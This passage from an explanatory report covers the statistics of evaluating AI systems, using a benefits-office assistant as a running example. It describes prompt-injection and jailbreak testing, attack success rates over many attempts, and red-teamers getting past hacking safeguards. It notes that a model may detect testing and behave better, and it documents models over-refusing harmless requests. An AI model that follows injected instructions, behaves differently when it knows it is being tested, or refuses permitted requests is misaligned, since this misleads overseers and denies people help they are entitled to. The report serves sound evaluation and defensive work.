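If the office treats the two scores as separate samples, the interval for the improvement is −0.4 to 8.4 points, which includes zero. But the assistants did equally well on 450 of the questions, so an unusually easy or hard set would have shifted both scores together. A paired comparison uses the 50 questions on which they differed. The new assistant did better on 35 of these and worse on 15, and the interval narrows to about 1 to 7 points. The office could use the same method on its translated questions to compare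 languages.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise further. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If each model answers each problem once and the analyst ignores the pairing, their scores have to differ by 12 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

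Very small improvements take many runs to confirm. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement on their 500 tasks takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36, as reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026). Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka themselves ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on a single task. Identical runs differed more than the combinations did on average. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead between 28% and 44% of the time.

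### Related questions count for less

The formulas so far assume that the test items are independent. Often they are not. Five versions of a question about rent arrears will tend to succeed or fail together, because they depend on the same page of guidance. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

*m* is the number of items in each cluster of related items, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a cluster. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would provide the same information.

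The office's faithfulness score of 0.94 might come from 300 answers with four claims each. If the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 1,200 claims give as much information as 480 independent ones. The margin of error rises from 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. If the claims in an answer always succeeded or failed together, the correlation would be 1 and the office would have the equivalent of 300 independent observations.

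Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks with Anthropic models. MGSM contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the correlation between versions of the same problem made the standard error 1.88 times as large. This is a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error more than tripled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. Because the increase varies so much between benchmarks, testers have to measure the correlation in their own data.

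### The benchmark's own questions or all such questions

How much uncertainty to report also depends on the claim. Wang mentions a driving theory test with a published list of questions. If a learner has to know only those questions, the choice of questions isn't a source of chance. But claimants will ask the benefits assistant questions that aren't in its test, so the choice of test questions is a source of chance in its score.

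*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on a benchmark's own questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on all similar questions. NIST explains that the usual standard error, based on the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. This is because it includes uncertainty from which questions happened to be chosen, which doesn't matter if the claim covers only those questions. Two models may therefore differ clearly on a particular benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar questions in general.

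Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard technique in other fields. In the simplest form of the model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the system's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are random draws from a wider population. Fitting the model to many systems' answers helps to tell whether a low score comes from a weak system or a hard set of questions.

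The method gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, but with narrower confidence intervals, when tested on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. It needs more assumptions than averaging does, and the narrower intervals can be trusted only if those assumptions are reasonable. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers assigned. The writers may have misjudged how hard the questions were, or different questions may be hard for people and for language models.

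The method can also show what kind of further testing would help most. A set of the models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, the models were more consistent when asked the same question again, but their performance varied more between questions. If the benefits office saw that pattern in its own results, it should write more questions. If the answers to each question kept changing, as they did more often on the logic problems, asking the same questions several times would help more.

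## What does a pass count on a fixed red-team suite count?

The third result in the benefits assistant's documentation is "0 failures on 300 red-team prompts". Not all red-teaming produces a count. In open-ended red-teaming, testers look for failures that nobody has thought of yet by trying whatever seems promising and following up anything odd, then describe what they find. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the result to an existence proof, because one harmful answer proves that the system can give one.

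Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking the model's safeguards against hacking and completed one of their assigned tasks. Anthropic can study how they did it, but nobody can use the result to calculate the next attacker's chance of success. Skilled testers drop approaches that fail and spend their time on those that nearly work, so their attempts aren't a representative sample of attacks.

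A fixed red-team suite is a set of adversarial prompts that testers write in advance and send unchanged to every system. Its results have a denominator, so they can be reported as a rate, usually called the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the rate normally counts goals rather than attacks. A goal is something the attacker wants, such as help with hiding income from the benefits office, and the attacker may make many attempts at it. The rate is the share of goals judged to have been met, given a stated number of attempts per goal. The office's zero is an attack success rate of 0% with the number of attempts unstated.

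### Five choices that determine the rate

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone. It also depends on how the testers try to elicit harm, how they score the answers, what kind of attacker they assume and how they sample. Changing any of these changes the number, even if the model stays the same. For a fixed suite, a reader needs to know five things:

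- **The prompts.** They determine which goals the suite covers and how hard it pushes.
- **The success criterion.** Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that scored the same attack with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the order.
- **The configuration.** Claude Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 86% of Anthropic's multi-turn child safety tests when it had no system prompt, and in 99% with the system prompt of the Claude.ai website.
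- **The attempts per goal.** More attempts give the attacker more chances.
- **The aggregation rule.** Testers have to decide how several attempts at one goal combine into a pass or a failure.

The attempts and the aggregation rule are the easiest to overlook because both can change while the prompts, judge and system stay the same.

### Counting prompts or counting responses

Suppose the office's testers sample five responses to each of the 300 prompts from two versions of the assistant, and each version gives 12 harmful responses out of 1,500. One version gives a single harmful response to each of 12 prompts, while the other gives four harmful responses out of five to each of three prompts.

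| | Failures spread out | Failures concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Prompts with at least one harmful response | 12 of 300 (4%) | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| Prompts with mostly harmful responses | 0 of 300 (0%) | 3 of 300 (1%) |

The unit of analysis is what the test counts, here either responses or prompts. Depending on the unit and the rule, the version with spread-out failures can score the same as the other version, four times worse, or better. Percentages of responses and of prompts also have different denominators, so "0.8%" and "4%" can describe the same test.

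Anthropic reports results by both attempt and scenario for some of its tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. One test gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Mythos 5, 0.45% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 8 scenarios. When Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects incoming material for hidden instructions, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose to 11. Chance could explain both changes, but a company that published only one of the two results could choose whether the safeguard appeared to help.

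A single percentage can also hide the pattern of failures. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 61 prompts that asked for malicious code or similar help, running each prompt ten times. The model refused in 89% of runs, which leaves about 67 of the 610 runs without a refusal. Those runs could come from seven prompts that the model nearly always failed to refuse, or they could be spread across all 61 prompts, about one per prompt. As with unsupported claims in a faithfulness score, the two patterns need different remedies.

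### From one attempt to many

If an attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The expression in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* fail. With *p* at 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 14% for 15 attempts and 87% for 200. A developer who reports a rate of 1% and a critic who reports 87% could therefore both be right about the same system.

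Published rates rise with the number of attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) contains a prompt injection test in which the model operates a computer through its screen. The card for Claude Opus 5 contains a different test, built with the security company Gray Swan and others, which covers coding, computer use and other tools. The table compares the results with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate, which are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

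| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February test) | 17.8% | 78.6% by 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July test) | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July test) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July test) | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

The main reason is that goals differ in difficulty. The formula holds for a single goal with its own *p*, but the published single-attempt rate is an average over many goals. Suppose three 100-prompt suites each have an average single-attempt rate of 1%.

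| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every prompt | 1% | 14% | 87% |
| 10% on ten prompts, 0% on the rest | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| 50% on two prompts, 0% on the rest | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Once an attacker has succeeded on the easy prompts, further attempts at them don't raise the count, and attempts at the impossible ones never succeed. The more the prompts vary in difficulty, the sooner the success rate levels off.

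Claude Opus 5's results on computer use are an extreme case, because all the successful attacks were in one scenario. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, one would expect at least one success in about nine of them. Instead, the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 13.

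Attempts may also influence one another. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better on later attempts, which would make the rate rise faster than the formula predicts. The attacker in the February test could refine its attacks this way, but the rate rose more slowly than predicted, so differences between the scenarios probably mattered more.

The benefits office can't calculate a rate for 15 attempts from a published rate for one, or the other way round, so it has to ask for the rate at the number of attempts that matches its own situation. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't make hundreds of attempts, because repeated attempts are more likely to be detected. On a public website, though, many people may each try once. If a single success could expose the whole claimants' database, the office should care about the chance of at least one success among all those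 attempts. If each success only helps one person make one false claim, the total harm depends on the average single-attempt rate multiplied by the number of attempts.

### One attempt compared with the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found a widely cited comparison that mixed up these quantities. A research team had tested a new attack method and an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat. The team concluded that the new method was more effective because it had a reported success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for the established one.

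The team generated one response per prompt for the established method and 392 per prompt for the new one, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge ruled on that one. If each response to a prompt had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 independent responses would be harmful 98% of the time. The two rates estimate different things, so the comparison can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given both methods 392 attempts.

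To find out how much of the difference came from the settings and how much from repetition, they generated 49 responses to each of the same 100 prompts under every one of the 49 settings. The single-attempt rate stayed close to 20% under almost all of them, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the model's wording more random. Under those settings, the chance of success fell for many prompts, while more prompts went from almost no chance to a small one. This barely changed the average, but with 49 attempts a small chance often becomes a success.

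In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain prompts, with no attack method, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, the best had scored 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the success credited to attack methods came from repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues want studies that report a best-of-*k* rate to show that the method clearly beats plain prompts repeated the same number of times.

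Readers often can't check this themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define attack success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code. Nobody can correct such a comparison later unless the testers recorded the result of every attempt. If the office's testers kept every response and verdict, they could recalculate the rate under any rule that uses no more attempts than they made.

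### Harmful prompts that are not harmful

Another problem with the earlier study was its 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories of misuse, which the researchers had designed to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Even without any attack method, the prompts were counted as successful at the first attempt between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and up to 94% in some categories. Rates this high suggest that either the models were remarkably unsafe or the prompts were flawed.

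Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found one in the adult content category that asked how adult website subscriptions work, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, was borderline for seven, and was clearly acceptable for two. A model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine prompts would have had an attack success rate of 90%, yet the earlier study presented a rate of more than 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category as a failure to enforce the policy.

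Measurement theorists would say these prompts lack content validity, meaning they don't properly represent the subject the test is supposed to cover. Even with a perfect judge, the test would only measure how often models answer questions they are mostly allowed to answer.

In the benefits office, this problem would make a score of zero failures worse than it sounds. The suite might include "What happens if I forget to declare my savings?" because the person who wrote it was thinking of fraud. A caseworker would think of a worried claimant and want the assistant to answer. If 60 of the 300 prompts were like this and the judge counted any answer as a failure, the assistant could score zero only by refusing 60 reasonable questions.

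The office can guard against this with little effort. Before the test, two caseworkers could mark each prompt as one the assistant should refuse, one it should answer, or one that is debatable. The testers would calculate the attack success rate only from the prompts that both caseworkers want refused. The prompts that both want answered belong in a separate test of unnecessary refusals.

### Suites that every model passes

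A suite is saturated when nearly every system scores close to perfect, so the scores no longer distinguish between systems. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on Agent Red Teaming, a well-known suite of prompt injection attacks, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

A system can score perfectly on a saturated suite and still have serious weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 0% attack success rate on an earlier version of the computer-use test, even with 200 attempts per scenario, when it was allowed to reason at length before acting. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger attacker. In the February card, Anthropic reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 against both attackers, in the same mode and without additional safeguards. The older attacker's success rate was still 0%, while the stronger one's was 78.6%, which matches success in 11 of the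 14 scenarios that Anthropic lists for this kind of test in July.

Claude Opus 5's results on elections are even closer to the office's case. Anthropic sent the model 300 election-related prompts that broke its usage policy, such as a single request for prohibited help, and the model gave no harmful responses. Anthropic also ran 120 conversations, ten for each of 12 scenarios, in which a simulated user gradually escalated their requests. The model behaved appropriately throughout in 91% of these. The two tests use different criteria, and not every inappropriate response is dangerous. But a reader who saw only "0 failures on 300 prompts" would have had no reason to expect inappropriate behavior in about 9% of the conversations.

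Harder prompts don't always make a saturated suite useful again. In February, Anthropic described its handwritten set of about 6,000 harmful and harmless prompts as saturated. It generated 140,000 new ones, half of them harmful requests with a less obvious intent. Claude Opus 4.6 still gave harmless responses to 99.18% of the harmful ones, compared with 99.28% for Claude Opus 4.5. With so many prompts, the difference was statistically significant, but reviewers who read the responses found no meaningful difference in safety.

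In discussing saturation, Kaur treats a test as informative to the extent that safe and unsafe systems would get different results on it. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of system doesn't help distinguish them, and neither does a suite that both kinds pass.

The office could apply this idea by running the 300 prompts on a deliberately weakened copy of its assistant, without the filter or the safety instructions. If the weakened copy fails on 40 prompts and the real assistant on none, the suite can detect at least the loss of those protections. If the weakened copy also has no failures, the published zero may be due more to easy prompts than to anything the office did. Even with a good suite, how much a clean result can establish depends on the number of prompts and on how rare the failures are.

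### Refusals of harmless requests

An assistant can pass a suite of harmful prompts by refusing everything, so testers also measure over-refusal, or how often it declines requests it should have answered. They use a second set of prompts that sound sensitive but are acceptable. Without the over-refusal rate, a reader can't tell whether a better pass rate came from better judgement or from more refusals.

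In the coding test with 61 malicious prompts, Anthropic also ran 61 sensitive but permitted tasks, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests, slightly more than Claude Opus 5's 89.0%. But it helped with only 91.6% of the permitted tasks, compared with 99.8% for Claude Opus 5. Someone who saw only the refusal rates would choose Claude Sonnet 5 without knowing that it doesn't help with about one in twelve permitted tasks.

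The same trade-off can appear within one model. With the Claude.ai system prompt, Claude Opus 5's harmless response rate on single harmful requests rose from 96.3% to 98.5%, but its over-refusal rate also rose, from 0.09% to 0.47%. Most people would accept this trade-off because over-refusal is still low, but they can judge it only because Anthropic published both figures.

Suites of harmless prompts can also be too easy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of the harmless English prompts in Anthropic's standard set. It refused 8.5% of a harder set, in which Anthropic added elaborate justifications and academic framing to harmless questions. In one example, a medical student describes a presentation at length before asking about the common symptoms of chemical exposure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the detail as a possible attempt to seem legitimate and declined. Claude Opus 4.6 answered, and it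 refused 0.04% of the harder set. The two models' scores on the harder harmful prompts differed by less than a percentage point.

This matters to a benefits office because claimants often explain their whole situation before they ask anything. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 questions a month, and 20 of them are requests for help with fraud. A stricter system prompt raises the refusal rate on those 20 from 95% to 100%, which stops one more request a month. If the over-refusal rate rises from 0.1% to 1.5% at the same time, the assistant turns away about 140 more honest claimants. The office may still prefer the stricter prompt if that one request could do great damage, but a pass count alone would not show the increase in over-refusals.

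A refusal can also be unsafe. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Claude Opus 5 sometimes explained its refusals so thoroughly that the explanation could help the user. For instance, when it declined to assist with coordinated fake social media posts, it gave details that might help someone anticipate how platforms detect them. A judge that checks only for a refusal would have passed that response.

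### What a fixed suite is good for

The office still has reason to keep its 300 prompts. Kaur accepts many of the criticisms of red-team scores but rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, because they can support some specific claims well. A fixed suite's most obvious advantage is that testers can repeat it. If they keep the prompts, judge, settings and number of attempts the same, a large change in the score must come from the system or from chance, and the office can estimate the part due to chance.

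Comparisons between versions are therefore much more convincing than the scores themselves. Anthropic reports a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded at least once in 81 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Claude Opus 5. Neither number gives the chance that a real user's browser will be successfully attacked, because Anthropic chose strong attacks and made sure the model saw them. But the fall from 81 to 11 is good evidence that the newer model resists those attacks better.

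Rerunning a suite also shows whether a system has got worse, a practice software developers call regression testing. Claude Opus 5's harmless response rate on single requests was 96.3%, down from 97.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The margins of error were below 0.2 points, so the drop was unlikely to be chance. Anthropic traced it mainly to responses about illegal drugs and eating disorders that gave too much practical detail. A programme can rerun such a suite after every update for little money.

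The comparison is valid only if everything else stays the same. In the February coding test, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic reported successes in 23 of 40 coding scenarios against the newer Claude Opus 4.8, in a test with the same name and number of attempts. But the July attacker had trained on the scenarios in advance, using earlier models, so the two results don't show that the newer model was far less safe.

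Scores on the same suite may not be comparable between models. Gray Swan's new prompt injection suite contains 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score isn't directly comparable with the others, because contestants had targeted that model. The suite therefore includes attacks developed against its particular weaknesses.

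Developers can also tune a system to a suite they know, deliberately or not. Keeping the prompts secret prevents this but can make results harder to explain. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 did unexpectedly worse on the Agent Red Teaming suite when it reasoned at length. Attackers with 100 attempts had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.8% without the lengthy reasoning. Anthropic couldn't find out why because it had no access to the scenarios or the model's responses.

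The benefits office could withhold its 300 prompts from the developer but let its own caseworkers read every failure. It could run the prompts after each change to the model, the system prompt, the filter or the guidance, with the same number of attempts, and compare the results prompt by prompt. Testers doing open-ended red teaming would supply new prompts as they discover problems, and the office should score those as a separate set, at least at first. When Anthropic adopted the stronger computer-use attacker, it also published results for the older one, so readers could see that Claude Opus 4.6 had improved on the old test and was still vulnerable on the new one.

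## What does a result of zero failures rule out?

The benefits assistant had no failures on 300 red-team prompts, but this doesn't show that it never fails. If it failed once in every 1,000 such requests, it would still pass all 300 prompts 74% of the time. The result does make high failure rates unlikely.

### The upper bound

If the assistant fails each prompt independently with probability *p*, it passes all *n* prompts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives this probability for 300 prompts.

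| True failure rate | Failures per 100,000 such requests | Chance of passing all 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 97% |

A system with a 2% failure rate would almost never produce the office's result, so the office can rule that rate out. It can't rule out 0.1%. Statisticians usually draw the line where the chance of a clean run is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open:

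upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For zero failures in 300 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. The published zero is therefore compatible with up to about 1,000 failures per 100,000 such requests.

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to *e*^(−*np*), and *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for samples of more than 30. They want surgeons to remember it when they read about complication rates of zero, or when they haven't yet seen a disastrous complication in their own patients.

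The bound is one-sided, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of 1.2% for the same result, so a report should state which kind it uses.

Whether 1.0% is low enough depends partly on traffic. If the assistant receives 20 requests for help with fraud each month, a 1% failure rate means two or three harmful answers a year. At the same rate, a national chatbot that receives 100,000 such requests a year could give 1,000 harmful answers.

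The bound is much weaker for any single kind of harm. If 50 of the 300 prompts tried to obtain another claimant's data, the upper bound for those requests is 5.8%. With six groups of 50, each group would have this bound, but averaging the six and reporting 5.8% for the whole test would be wrong. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. The six true rates are very unlikely to all be at their upper bounds at once, and the 300 prompts together still support the 1.0% figure.

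The formula also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 1.2%. Prompts written from the same template tend to pass or fail together, which weakens the result further. The prompts must also be new to the developer. Suppose the assistant failed on four prompts, the developer fixed those problems, and a second run gave the published zero. That run shows the fixes worked on those prompts, but the office can't use its result in the formula, because the developer changed the assistant until it passed. Finally, the bound covers only requests like the 300 in the test, and attackers who adapt their approach generally succeed more often than fixed prompts do.

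### A bound is a poor forecast

The upper bound is the highest failure rate that the result doesn't rule out, and the true rate is probably lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that such cautious figures can backfire when people base decisions on them. For example, the director might shut down the assistant because of a 1% failure rate that it probably doesn't have, and send claimants back to a phone line that gives wrong answers more often.

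The paper recommends a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior (a statement of what was believed before the test) and updates it with the result. A prior that represents complete ignorance doesn't solve the problem, because there are several such priors and they give different results. For 0 failures in 300, two common ones give average failure rates of 0.33% and 0.17%. The paper favors basing the prior on what is already known and stating that basis openly. If audits of the previous assistant found about one failure per 1,000 such requests, the office could start from that figure, and readers could object if they thought the new assistant was too different.

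### How far a clean run should change someone's mind

Kaur measures the evidence in a clean run by comparing two hypotheses. One is that the system has a worrying failure rate, and the other is that it has half that rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. For a run of *n* prompts with no failures, it is

((1 − lower rate) ÷ (1 − higher rate))^*n*

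AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A system with a 1% failure rate would pass all of them 0.5% of the time, and one with a 0.5% failure rate would do so 7.4% of the time. Zero failures is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur expresses this ratio in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, so a factor of 14 is 3.8 bits. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should be about 93% confident in the lower one after it.

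The same clean run is much weaker evidence when the failure rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. Systems with those rates would pass all 520 prompts 59% and 77% of the time. The ratio is only 1.3, or 0.4 bits, which should raise confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 56%. A clean run on the office's 300 prompts is weaker evidence still, with a ratio of 4.5 for the first pair of rates and 1.2 for the second.

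Kaur also asks whether a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. The answer depends on how common failures are. For four pairs of failure rates, the table uses Kaur's formulas to show which rate each result favours and by what likelihood ratio.

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Lower rate, 13.7 times | Lower rate, 6.8 times |
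| 0.2% and 0.1% | Lower rate, 1.7 times | Higher rate, 1.2 times |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Lower rate, 1.3 times | Higher rate, 1.5 times |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | Lower rate, 1.03 times | Higher rate, 1.9 times |

In every row, a failure on any one prompt is twice as likely at the higher rate, but the system also passed the other 519 prompts, which is evidence for the lower rate. That evidence is very weak when failures are rare, so the single failure still favours the higher rate by a factor of nearly two. The evidence from the passes gets stronger as failures become more common. A system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure suggests that the true rate is below 1%.

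For 520 prompts, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker below that. Kaur describes the clean run as outweighing a failure at a rate of 1%, which is a little misleading because both results favour the safer hypothesis at that rate. The two results favour different hypotheses, with the clean run stronger, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

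A single reproducible leak shows that the assistant can disclose another claimant's record, but a test run with no leaks is almost no evidence that it can't, since a system that leaks very rarely would usually pass too.

Kaur's paper is a preprint from the research arm of APIsec, a security company, and its failure rates are assumptions. But the mathematics is simple and the code is public, so readers can check the calculations.

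### Detecting an improvement

Suppose a developer claims to have halved a system's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test needs about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and a two-sided test needs about 4,700. With 520 prompts per system, the one-sided test has only a 23% chance of detecting it.

This is because the counts are so small. On 520 prompts, the old system should fail about 5 times and the new one about 3 times, but chance typically moves the difference between two such counts by almost 3. On 3,700 prompts, the expected counts are 37 and about 18. The expected difference is more than 18, while chance typically moves it by only 7 or so.

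A clean run of 520 is strong evidence, but a system with a 0.5% failure rate produces one only 7% of the time. It usually fails at least once, as the old system does, and the comparison is then inconclusive. The office can therefore use a few hundred prompts to rule out a high failure rate, but it would need thousands to show that an update had halved a low one.

### When failures are very rare

The number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. The table gives Kaur's figures for two standards of evidence. Under the first, a system with the stated failure rate would show zero failures less than 5% of the time. Under the second, zero failures would be at least 100 times as likely at half the stated rate as at the stated rate itself.

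| Failure rate of concern | Prompts for a pass chance below 5% | Prompts for a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The right standard depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a ratio of 100. Reaching that ratio at a failure rate of 1% takes fewer than a thousand prompts. At a failure rate of 0.1%, even the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to meet either standard.

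Kaur assumes that developers can feasibly test at most 100,000 prompts. For failure rates below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure could not double the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Rare failures can also occur on a single prompt, because a model may answer it differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some prompts produced harmful answers only after 10,000 or more samples. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a tester who samples ten answers has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a harmful one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers rates as low as one in a million. Such rates matter for a popular chatbot because many people may send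 it nearly the same prompt.

Exact confidence intervals remain valid for failures this rare, but they may not be very informative. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that their lower limit is often zero unless the tester collects an enormous number of samples. With a lower limit of zero, the test can't distinguish a system that rarely fails from one that never does.

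*Estimating Tail Risks* proposes a method that needs fewer samples. It combines steering, which pushes a model towards a chosen kind of output, with established techniques for estimating rare events. Those techniques often make the event more common on purpose, then correct the estimate to account for this. Steering usually requires access to the model's internal workings, so the office would probably have to ask the developer to do it.

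### Positive controls

A result of zero failures is informative only if the test would have caught an unsafe system. Drug researchers check for this with a positive control, a treatment already known to have the effect they are looking for. For example, most new drugs go through a trial to find out whether they lengthen the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical activity. *The thorough QT/QTc study 4 years after the implementation of the ICH* (Darpo, 2010) explains that this trial includes both a placebo and a positive control, and is large enough to exclude an effect of more than 10 milliseconds. If the trial failed to detect the positive control's effect, finding no effect from the new drug would not be reassuring.

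The equivalent in AI testing is a model known to be unsafe. If a test would fail to catch that model, a new model's passing the test is no evidence that it is safe. In Kaur's terms, a clean run is then equally likely from a safe or an unsafe system, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many prompts the testers use. Kaur writes that developers routinely build models they know to be unsafe but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

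The weakened copy of the assistant, without its filter or safety instructions, is a simple positive control. But a suite that detects the removal of every protection could still miss a subtler fault. The office might therefore ask the developer for a second copy with a more realistic fault, such as disclosing a claimant's address to anyone who says they are a relative. If none of the 300 prompts reveals the fault in this copy, zero failures on the real assistant is no evidence that it doesn't have the same fault.

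Good controls also let evaluators learn from a few thorough attacks. Suppose the office hires skilled testers to spend a week trying to extract another claimant's record. They succeed in 90% of weeks against copies with a known leak and in 10% against versions the office considers safe. One unsuccessful week against the new assistant is then nine times as likely if the assistant is safe as if it has such a leak. Kaur uses the same rates as an illustration, and calculates that a fixed suite would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

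The success rate against safe versions matters just as much. If the testers counted something as a success in 85% of weeks even against those versions, an unsuccessful week would be only 1.5 times as likely for a safe assistant as for an unsafe one.

The unit of counting also changes from the message to the whole attempt. A tester who sends 100 messages in a week, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt, and counting the messages as 100 independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. To get a second trial, the office would need another tester to start over without knowing what the first one learned.

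In practice, the office would have to estimate both success rates from a few expensive trials. The known-unsafe copies may also be easier to catch than a real fault, especially if the new model can detect that it is being tested and then behaves better.

### What software engineers do about very low failure rates

Safety engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Aviation rules required that catastrophic failures in civil aircraft occur less than once in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

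In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would have to be tested for an average of 1.1 million years before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from the other direction, asking what a period without failures says about the future. For someone with no prior belief about the system, the chance that it runs without failure for a further time *t*, after a failure-free time *t*₀, is

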